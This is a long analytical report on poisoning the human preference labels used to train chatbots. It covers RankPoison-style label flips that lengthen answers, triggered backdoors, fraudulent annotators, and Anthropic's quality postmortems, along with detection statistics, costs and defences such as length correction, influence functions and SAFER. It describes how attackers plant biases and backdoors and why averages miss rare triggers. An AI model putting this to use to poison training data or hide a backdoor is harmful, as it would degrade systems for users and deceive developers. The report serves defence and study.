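They also found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest this is because ordinary votes have little to do with the attacker's topic, so they don't counteract the poisoned ones. But a large company collects far more than 10,000 votes and may filter them, so the experiment does not show how many poisoned votes an attacker would need against ChatGPT or Claude.

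Hillel and colleagues did not measure answer length or helpfulness. Their only general test was TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Scores barely changed, but a model could become much wordier and still score just as well.

A user could try the same trick with length, by asking for either one sentence or five paragraphs and voting for the five paragraphs. The model can already write long answers, just as it can already write insecure code, which should help the attacker. But every answer has a length, so other users' ordinary votes would interfere with this attack far more than with a claim about an imaginary animal. Lengthening answers on one narrow topic is therefore more plausible than lengthening all of them, though nobody appears to have tested either.

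### Careless and fraudulent annotators

Companies can vet paid annotators more easily than anonymous users, but reporting on the industry suggests that the vetting has often failed. Futurism describes internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained about Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. One of Scale AI's programmes was supposed to have experts in relevant fields help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish, false information and text copied from a chatbot. Many of these contractors reportedly still got paid.

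Some data labellers work under false identities. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake accounts on data-labelling platforms. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The labelling companies ban such sales. To reduce cheating, Scale AI has also barred users in some countries from projects, but its internal documents describe years of trouble with fraudulent and duplicate accounts.

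These people wanted money and had no interest in what the models learned, and a small share of random mistakes does little damage. The trade in accounts is more worrying because someone who buys dozens of them might be able to label enough of a large dataset to carry out RankPoison, and the false labels would seem to come from people who independently agree.

Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices may not expose flipped labels either. OwnYourAI's *Aligning to Illusions*, a research summary, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped annotators' preferences. The annotators failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some invented reasons for choices they had not made. The figure is secondhand, so it needs some caution. If it is roughly right, a vendor's employee could flip labels after the annotators had finished, and the annotators might defend the flipped labels.

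### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its chatbot Claude gave worse answers. Software faults and product decisions caused the problems, not training data, so these cases are relevant here only to how quickly a company detects a loss of quality. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September of that year. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) mainly concerns Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

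| Fault | Dates | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 (September 18 on the last platform) | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Faulty selection of the next token | August 25 or 26 to September 4, 2025 (September 12 for one model) | Worse answers that came and went |
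| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd decisions |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Worse code |

The faults of 2025 were hard to find partly because each affected only some requests. The routing error began with 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, while others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints contradicted one another. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, which made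 the problem harder to investigate. A backdoor with an uncommon trigger would also affect only some requests and lead to contradictory complaints.

In 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's reasoning to prevent long delays and save users' allowances. It knew this would make Claude Code slightly less capable, and its evaluation correctly showed a decline, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

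A bug was deleting Claude's reasoning, which made its answers worse. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour's break, but the software went on clearing it at every turn. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The bug probably also made the tool more expensive to use. Claude normally stores text it has already processed, because reusing it costs less than processing it again, but the missing reasoning prevented this. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

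Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to its prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and found that the instruction had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Poisoned labels that favour short answers might do similar damage.

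In both years, users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate, but at first it could not tell them apart from the normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had already cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had denied a real problem. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but customers who see only worse answers can't tell whether the cause is a bug, cost-cutting or sabotage.

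Anthropic could at least undo each fault by reversing a change to its software or settings. A company that found poison in its preference data could go back to an older model, but the poison would return if the company trained its next model on the same pairs. Finding the cause would also cost more. Anthropic could delete one line of a prompt and rerun its evaluations. To test a suspect batch of preference pairs the same way, a company would have to retrain the model without that batch.

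## Measuring longer answers, lower quality and their cost

Before a company pays to retrain a model without a suspect batch, it needs some sign that the batch has had an effect. It can look in the labels, the reward model's scores and the chatbot's answers. Checking the labels is cheapest because it requires no training.

### What to measure at each stage

Two numbers measure how much a set of labels favors longer answers: the share of pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one, and the average length of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. Flipping 5% of all labels so that the longer answer is chosen raises the share by 5 percentage points. If the answers in the flipped pairs differ by 100 tokens on average, the flips raise the average gap across all pairs by 10 tokens, because the average gap in the flipped pairs goes from −100 to +100.

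A developer should calculate both numbers separately for each vendor, annotator and kind of question. By the same statistical standard as the sample sizes below, about 1,550 pairs from each of two batches are enough to distinguish a batch in which the longer answer wins 47% of the time from one in which it wins 42%. But the comparison needs a batch that the attacker did not poison, and two honest vendors can differ because they labelled different questions. Length statistics cannot detect flips that lower accuracy without changing length.

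The developer should test the reward model on pairs of equally good answers to the same prompt that differ in length, and record how often the longer answer scores higher and by how many points. In the RankPoison experiments, how often the longer answer scored higher was, by itself, a poor predictor of the chatbot's answer length.

A more basic weakness of a fixed set of test answers is that no score computed on it can show whether an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model worked, or instead shifted the bias to another trait or overcorrected. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the fixed set may not contain. They therefore recommend scoring the answers that a chatbot produces when it optimises for the reward, starting from at least two different models, and tracking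 length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. The same precaution makes sense for poisoned labels, because their effect may also be largest on answers that only the trained chatbot writes.

The chatbot's own answers matter most, and they are best compared with those of a clean control, a chatbot trained the same way from the same starting model but on labels the developer trusts. Few companies have one ready, but they could train one on a smaller set of data they labelled themselves, or retrain the chatbot leaving out one vendor's data at a time.

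Whether a developer notices a loss of quality also depends on the test used. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty in training, the chatbot became less accurate on TriviaQA, where it writes its own answers to factual questions, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change.

### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot's answers all have 300 tokens. After an update, 99 out of 100 still do, but one has 5,000. The average rises to 347 tokens, about the same as if every answer had grown by 16%. In the first case, the median stays at 300 and a few users get a very long answer. In the second, everyone gets slightly more text. A limit on answer length would fix the first problem but not the second.

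*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measured such extremes by giving nine chatbots ordinary-looking requests that invite very long answers, such as one for 1,200 trivia questions about space exploration. Every answer was stopped at 5,000 tokens. Each chatbot answered 100 prompts of each of nine types, and answered each prompt four times. For comparison, it also answered 100 everyday prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations. The main outcome is the whole distribution of answer lengths. The paper summarises the upper end of that distribution with the cap-saturation rate, the share of answers that exceed 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens.

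Answers reached the limit most often when the prompt demanded an extreme length or asked for text that takes many tokens to write, such as the numbers up to 10,000 spelled out in words. Several models wrote nearly up to the limit even in answers that an automatic judge classed as refusals, so a count of refusals is a poor guide to cost.

Feiglin and colleagues report that the everyday prompts rarely led to answers above any of the three thresholds, but this can't be true of GPT-5 at the 1,000-token threshold. Its answers to these prompts averaged 1,933 tokens with a limit of 5,000, so at least 23% of them must have exceeded 1,000. A developer who wants an alarm for unusual length should set a separate threshold for each model, such as the length that 99% of the clean control's answers stay below.

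Even with nothing changed, four of the nine models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, sometimes gave answers to the same BenchOverflow prompt that differed in length by more than 1,000 tokens. A developer who sees one huge answer should therefore repeat the prompt before drawing conclusions. If only one answer in 100 is enormous, a tester needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

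### When the judge prefers longer answers

Quality is harder to measure than token count, and the usual shortcut is to have a language model compare two answers. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the result is the chatbot's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much length alone can change this win rate. They changed only the prompt, asking the chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, but it fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for detail.

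That range of 41 points is much larger than the loss a cautious saboteur would aim for. If a poisoned chatbot were slightly less accurate but much wordier, such a judge could easily prefer it. This may explain GPT-4's mild preference for the RankPoison chatbot.

Dubois and colleagues corrected the win rate with a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. For chatbot $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, they model the probability that the chatbot wins as

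$$\sigma\left(s_m - s_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_m)-\mathrm{len}(y_b)}{D}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $s$ is a model's general strength, $D$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi$ is how strongly a model responds to that difficulty. The middle term is the effect of length. Because tanh levels off, the step from 1,000 to 2,000 extra tokens counts for much less than the step from 0 to 1,000. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, the researchers delete the middle term and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

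| Win rate when the prompt asks for | Concise answer | Nothing special | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, before correction | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before correction | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, before correction | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

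The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For Claude 2.1 it narrows the range only from 15 points to 12, although the relative improvement is larger because the corrected win rates are higher. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, because a chatbot asked to be concise can leave out something useful.

The corrected ranking also agrees better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Those votes were not corrected for length at the time, so the result suggests that the GPT-4 judge favoured longer answers more than people did.

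A developer can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey length limits and then varied the limits. The corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no obvious right length, and proposes putting an explicit limit in the prompt. Explicit limits would also be a good test for length poisoning, because exceeding one is a clear failure even if the judge favors long answers.

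AlpacaEval's baseline dates from 2023, and a strong current chatbot would probably beat it on most instructions, so a small decline would be hard to see. A developer testing for poisoning would do better to keep the regression but use the clean control as the baseline.

### Style control on Arena

People favour longer answers too. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one. The website ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024 the research group that then ran it added a correction for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It models the probability that chatbot $A$ beats chatbot $B$ as

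$$\sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + c_3 z_3 + c_4 z_4\big)$$

where the four $z$ values stand for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, $z_1$ is a normalised version of

$$\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_A) - \mathrm{len}(y_B)}{\mathrm{len}(y_A) + \mathrm{len}(y_B)}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. The ranking then uses only the strengths $s$.

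Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer whose relative length advantage is one standard deviation would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

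Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ*, in a copy from September 2026, mentions as part of the ranking model. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the uncorrected ranking became the default for search in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chats. Arena has also tried correcting for emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

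A public leaderboard is of little use for detecting poisoning because it doesn't include a clean version of the same chatbot for comparison. But LMArena, as the company was then called, has released its ranking code, including the style correction, so a developer can fit the same formula to votes between a suspect chatbot and a clean control.

### When the correction hides something

The length correction can remove real improvements as well as the effect of padding. Suppose an updated chatbot gives longer answers and wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, a lead of 0.41 on the scale inside $\sigma$. If the regression attributes 0.25 of that lead to length, the corrected win rate is 54%. This figure is right if the extra words are padding, but too low if they supply a missing step in a recipe or a warning about a medicine.

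The regression cannot separate these cases, because it shows only that longer answers win. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and better, and suggests randomised trials. A developer could have an editor cut the padding from half of the long answers, chosen at random, and check whether the edited answers win less often.

Feiglin and colleagues ran a rougher experiment of this kind in BenchOverflow. They repeated the everyday prompts with a reminder to be concise and precise, and had a language model judge whether each answer was complete.

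| | Average answer, in tokens, without and with the reminder | Complete answers, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933, 1,365 | 93.2%, 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310, 112 | 90.2%, 76.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 647, 51 | 93.2%, 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301, 152 | 85.8%, 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465, 150 | 62.5%, 47.0% |

GPT-5 shortened its answers by 29% without scoring lower on this measure, so much of the removed text was probably unnecessary. The other models shortened theirs far more and gave fewer complete answers. Most of the answers that were no longer complete were still partial answers, which usually means they left out detail. The judge may have marked some answers down merely for being short, although human reviewers largely agreed with it on 100 samples.

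The length correction can also hide damage. If a chatbot gives curt, useless answers to some questions, it will lose those comparisons, but the regression may attribute the losses to brevity and discount them. Dubois and colleagues anticipated that a developer could exploit this by cutting short a model's bad answers. To discourage this, they weakly penalise large length coefficients, so that poor results are attributed first to the model. That safeguard might also help against the triggered helpfulness attack in PoisonBench, if the poisoned model's answers are as short as the training pairs suggest, but nobody appears to have tried it.

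A length-corrected win rate is least useful when poisoning only adds padding. If the poisoned chatbot gives the same content in more words, a perfect correction returns its win rate to exactly 50%. The developer would correctly conclude that quality held, but the answers would still cost more to generate. A corrected win rate therefore needs to be reported with the average answer length. The uncorrected win rate is also worth reporting, because users receive the answers at their real length.

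### How many answers to compare

The calculations here use a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, which are common choices. The significance level means that a test finds a difference in 5% of cases when the models do not differ. The power means that it detects a real difference of the stated size in 80% of cases. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84.

Suppose that poisoning lowers a chatbot's win rate against the clean control from 50% to 48%. The number of comparisons needed is

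$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.52}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

If the developer instead compares each chatbot with a third one and compares the two win rates, the number is about 9,800 for each. With only the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, each scored as a win or loss, a developer could reliably detect a fall only if it were at least about 5 points. With the 80 questions of the Vicuna test, which Cho and colleagues used, the fall would have to be at least about 15 points.

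Ties reduce the number of comparisons needed because they make the results vary less. If 70% of comparisons end in a tie, as they did when GPT-4 rated the RankPoison chatbot, and each tie counts as half a win, about 1,500 comparisons are enough to detect the same 2-point fall.

For average length, with $s$ for the standard deviation of the answer lengths and $d$ for the increase to detect, each model has to write

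$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

answers. On the everyday prompts in BenchOverflow, the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 0.7 times the mean. The limit of 5,000 tokens keeps these figures down, so a standard deviation equal to the mean is a reasonable cautious assumption.

| Increase in average length | SD 0.4 times the mean | SD 0.7 times the mean | SD equal to the mean |
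|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 10% | 250 | 770 | 1,570 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,100 | 6,300 |

An increase like RankPoison's would therefore be easy to detect in an afternoon with a clean control. Detecting smaller increases takes far more answers, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the lengths prompt by prompt reduces that number. In BenchOverflow, the answer lengths of two related Llama models on the same prompts had a correlation of about 0.7. With that correlation, and a standard deviation equal to the mean, about 1,900 prompts would be enough to detect a 5% increase.

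A backdoor is much harder to find through averages. If a trigger doubles the length of answers but appears in only one prompt in 100, the overall average rises by 1%, and a test on ordinary prompts would need about 157,000 answers from each model. A tester who knew the trigger would need about 16 answers from each. Splitting the prompts into groups, for example by their first words, can help a tester who doesn't know the trigger, but 100 tests at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms even when nothing is wrong.

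These numbers are for comparing two fixed chatbots. If a developer trains twice on the same clean data, random choices in training will produce two slightly different chatbots, and with enough answers, even that difference will be statistically significant. Suppose the average answer length of clean chatbots varies by 3% from one training run to another. To attribute a 5% increase to the data, the developer would need six or seven runs on the suspect labels and as many on clean ones. Training a large model a dozen times costs far more than generating a few thousand answers.

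### From a change to its cause

Even a well-established increase in length is weak evidence of poisoning, because many ordinary changes can also make answers longer, such as a new system prompt or harder questions from users. Feiglin and colleagues note that answer length can also depend heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the chatbot picks its next token. Sometimes the measurement changes while the chatbots stay the same. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new source, in which prompts tended to be longer and harder, and warned that scores could shift slightly.

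A developer can rule out several of these causes without retraining. The developer can have the old and new chatbots answer the same saved prompts, with the same system prompt and temperature. If the answers match in length, the cause lies in the product or its users. If the new chatbot is still wordier, the cause lies in its training, and the developer can train it again without the suspect batch.

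If the wordiness then disappears, the batch caused it, but the annotators may have liked thorough answers or been told to prefer them. An honest preference for detail and a deliberate attack can produce identical labels. To show intent, a company would need evidence from outside the model, such as a record that someone changed the labels after the annotators submitted them.

### What the extra tokens cost

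RankPoison added 22.5 tokens to the average answer. Over a billion answers, that is 22.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, they cost

$$\frac{22.5 \times 10^9}{10^6} \times \$20 = \$450{,}000$$

The cost is proportional to the price, so at $5 per million it would be $112,500. The provider itself spends less than this if its price includes a profit.

The figure is small partly because RankPoison's chatbots wrote short answers. A 36% increase on Claude Sonnet's average of 310 tokens in BenchOverflow would be about 112 tokens, or $2.2 million over a billion answers at the same price. On GPT-5's average of 1,933 tokens, it would be about $14 million, though GPT-5's count came from the provider and may include reasoning that the user never sees. A reminder to be concise shortened GPT-5's answers by 568 tokens, which would save $11 million over a billion answers.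 Ordinary wordiness can therefore cost almost as much as a successful attack, and a company that has never tried to reduce it is unlikely to notice the attack from its bill.

In a conversation, the model also has to process its earlier answers again each time the user writes. If every answer has $e$ extra tokens, a conversation with $T$ answers has $eT$ extra tokens of output and $eT(T-1)/2$ extra tokens of input. With ten answers and 22.5 extra tokens in each, that is 225 tokens of output and about 1,010 of input. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the extra input costs 90% as much as the extra output. Over 100 answers, as in a long programming session, it costs nearly ten times as much as the extra output. If the provider stores the processed text and charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it, the 90% for ten answers falls to 9%.

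Longer answers also take longer to generate. At 50 tokens a second, 22.5 extra tokens take about half a second, and the 696 that a 36% increase would add to GPT-5's average take about 14 seconds. A program that needs the complete answer is delayed by the full amount, but someone reading the text as it appears may hardly notice, since the model generates text faster than most people read.

Longer answers may also delay other customers. Feiglin and colleagues note that long outputs occupy memory and processing capacity that other users of a shared service need. A server that is busy 70% of the time will be busy 95% of the time if every answer takes 36% longer. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait would grow more than tenfold. Delays would grow less in real services, which process many answers at once and can add machines at extra cost.

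The largest harm may be the time readers lose. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, 22.5 tokens take about four seconds to read. Over a billion answers, that comes to more than a million hours if people read every word.

### Whether long answers frustrate people

Votes on Arena suggest that many people do not mind longer answers, since length was the style feature that helped a chatbot most. But Arena users compare two answers side by side, usually pay nothing for them and may never have to act on what they read. Someone who likes thorough answers there could still tire of them at work.

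The experiments described so far cannot settle this. BenchOverflow did not measure user satisfaction, and no users rated the RankPoison chatbot's answers. Anthropic's attempt to make Claude write less led to complaints about worse code, so it shows only that a limit on words can do harm.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a concise or a padded version of one chatbot, with the same content in both, and follow them for several weeks. Votes would be a poor outcome measure, since people may vote for answers that only look thorough. Researchers would learn more by recording how often people ask for a shorter answer, miss a fact in the answer, repeat a question or cancel their subscription. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, which opened in June 2026, already uses similar signals, such as retries, expressions of disapproval and whether users download the files an agent makes. Comparing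 these signals between padded and concise versions of the same agent would give a better estimate of the harm than counting tokens.

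## Defences: correcting length bias and finding bad labels

A developer can make the reward depend less on length or look for the false labels. The length corrections come from research on unpoisoned data, where the bias arises by accident.

### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction is to balance the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. Suppose the longer answer won 42 of 100 pairs before an attacker flipped five labels, and 47 afterwards. If the developer discards six pairs that the shorter answer won, each length wins 47 times, and the data no longer trains the reward model to prefer either. But this removes six honest labels and keeps all five false ones. If the flips also train the model to do something else, such as tolerate harmful answers, balancing the lengths won't prevent it.

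ODIN, a method from 2024, keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other to predict the annotators' choices without correlating with length. The developer then discards the length output and trains the chatbot on the other. The length output can absorb a preference for length from either honest annotators or an attacker, so ODIN should adapt to flipped labels much as balancing does.

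Length-corrected DPO changes the loss instead. It starts from the RLHF objective with a charge of $\alpha$ for every token, so that the chatbot maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$ minus the usual KL penalty. Solving for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{len}(y_w) - \mathrm{len}(y_l)\big)\right)$$

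The last term lets length account for part of each choice. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term equals 1, so the formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning before training starts. The pair's training update is then weighted by 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

This does not reduce the effect of a label flip. Swapping the labels on the second pair replaces a pull of 0.73 towards the short answer with a pull of 0.27 towards the long one. The total change is 1, the same as in ordinary DPO.

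In the toy example with two fixed answers, a correction can make the attack more effective. Suppose the long answer wins 60% of clean pairs, and the developer sets $\alpha$ so that the chatbot trained on them gives long and short answers equally often. If an attacker then raises the 60% to 65%, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 89%. Without the correction, the same attack raises it only from 98.3% to 99.8%. A developer who noticed the change in the poisoned chatbot could reset $\alpha$ to bring the share back to 50%.

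These predictions still need to be tested with a real attacker. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examines several length corrections, but its experiments used ordinary preference data.

### When less length means worse answers

Some questions need long answers, so correcting for length can introduce errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Bu and colleagues, in which balanced data and a reward model with two outputs each weakened the link between length and score. Both methods also predicted human preferences less accurately overall, and their error rates more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

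A correction can also push the chatbot towards a different fault, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Traits such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly with quality. If one of them no longer raises the reward, the chatbot can still raise it through the others.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a current Skywork reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each value of $\lambda$.

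| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states in those answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty caused both the fall in accuracy and the rise in confidence, because training without it had left them where they were.

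The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words, so the penalty discourages it. Reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This explanation is plausible, but confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so overconfidence accounts for little of the damage. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The accuracy figure for $\lambda = 8$ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one small model.

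Correcting for length could also end up rewarding flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a reward for brevity might favour them. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

A developer who adds a length penalty to correct a chatbot's wordiness could therefore end up with worse answers instead of wordy ones. The attacker would then have made the chatbot worse without choosing any labels for that purpose.

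### A correction that passes its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections that don't change the training data. Fein and colleagues' method removes the length direction from the reward model's internal vector. Huang and colleagues' (2025) method fits a smooth curve to scores plotted against length and subtracts that curve from the scores. In the tests, a small chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.

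| Reward model | Correlation of length and score within a prompt: original, direction removed, curve subtracted | Win rate of the new picks over the original ones: direction removed, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17, 0.01, 0.05 | 54.4%, 50.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13, 0.09, −0.07 | 51.5%, 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07, 0.03, −0.14 | 51.7%, 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09, 0.04, −0.23 | 51.8%, 51.2% |
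| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06, −0.01, −0.10 | 46.2%, 48.7% |

Across all prompts, subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, it left four of the five reward models preferring shorter ones. The curve probably includes differences between questions as if they were length bias, so subtracting it penalises long answers to every question. On grade-school mathematics, the same correction made all five models prefer longer answers.

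Removing the direction worked better, but it made the Allen Institute's model choose worse answers. That model was the only one that already penalised length within a prompt. The length-corrected win rates are mostly close to 50%, so neither method changed quality much.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had enough evidence to show it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. For five of the methods, including length-corrected DPO, quality fell in at least one reported setting.

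### Tracing damage back to a label

Influence functions estimate how the reward model would change if the developer left out one training pair. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on pair $i$, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $N$ the number of pairs. For a separate set of trusted pairs with average loss $L_{\text{trusted}}$, removing pair $i$ changes that loss by about

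$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

A negative value means the reward model would agree better with the trusted labels if it were trained without the pair. The developer can rank all pairs by this value and have people recheck those with the lowest values.

RankPoison's false labels escape loss-based filtering because they are on pairs that are nearly tied. Each label still pushes the reward model towards longer answers, though, and trusted pairs can reveal that push. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* applied this idea to labels it had flipped to favour longer answers.

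The toy reward model, whose only input is which answer is longer, shows the difficulty. Suppose the long answer wins 47% of the poisoned pairs and 42% of the trusted ones. Removing any one of the pairs that the long answer won would then reduce the trusted loss by the same amount. The ranking therefore ties 47 of every 100 pairs for first place, though only five of them have false labels. A real reward model uses many more features and can separate some of these pairs, but the labels of an honest annotator who likes thorough answers will still look much like an attacker's.

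The trusted pairs also have to test for the specific fault. To expose length inflation, they should include short, complete answers ranked above padded ones. To expose a backdoor, they must include prompts that contain the trigger, which the developer usually doesn't know. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a model with billions of parameters, so any practical version relies on an approximation.

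### Features that a person can read

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for recognisable concepts inside the reward model. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward model's internal vector as a combination of a few features, in this case at most 64 of 16,384. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as refusing a harmful request.

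To find the features that matter for safety, Shi and colleagues compared how active each one was in chosen and rejected answers. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the total activity of feature $i$ in the two groups, and $C$ for the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, they calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

OpenAI's GPT-4o read examples of the features with the largest positive or negative values and rated how relevant each was to safety. On a separate sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human annotators' ratings in more than 80% of cases. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating.

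Each answer then gets a value, which is the per-token activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones. The score for a preference pair is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's. A very low score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer.

Shi and colleagues used the scores to clean the data, by removing the lowest-scoring pairs, and to attack it, by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. They measured accuracy on the safety and chat questions of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2.

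| Training data | 1B model: safety, chat | 3B model: safety, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3%, 89.4% | 94.9%, 89.1% |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 93.0%, 91.1% | 94.3%, 92.7% |
| 4% removed by feature score | 94.2%, 90.8% | 96.5%, 90.9% |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 92.8%, 84.1% | 93.9%, 84.6% |
| 5% flipped where the reward model saw the widest gap | 77.7%, 57.5% | 81.1%, 54.5% |
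| 5% flipped by feature score | 71.8%, 91.3% | 75.1%, 90.5% |

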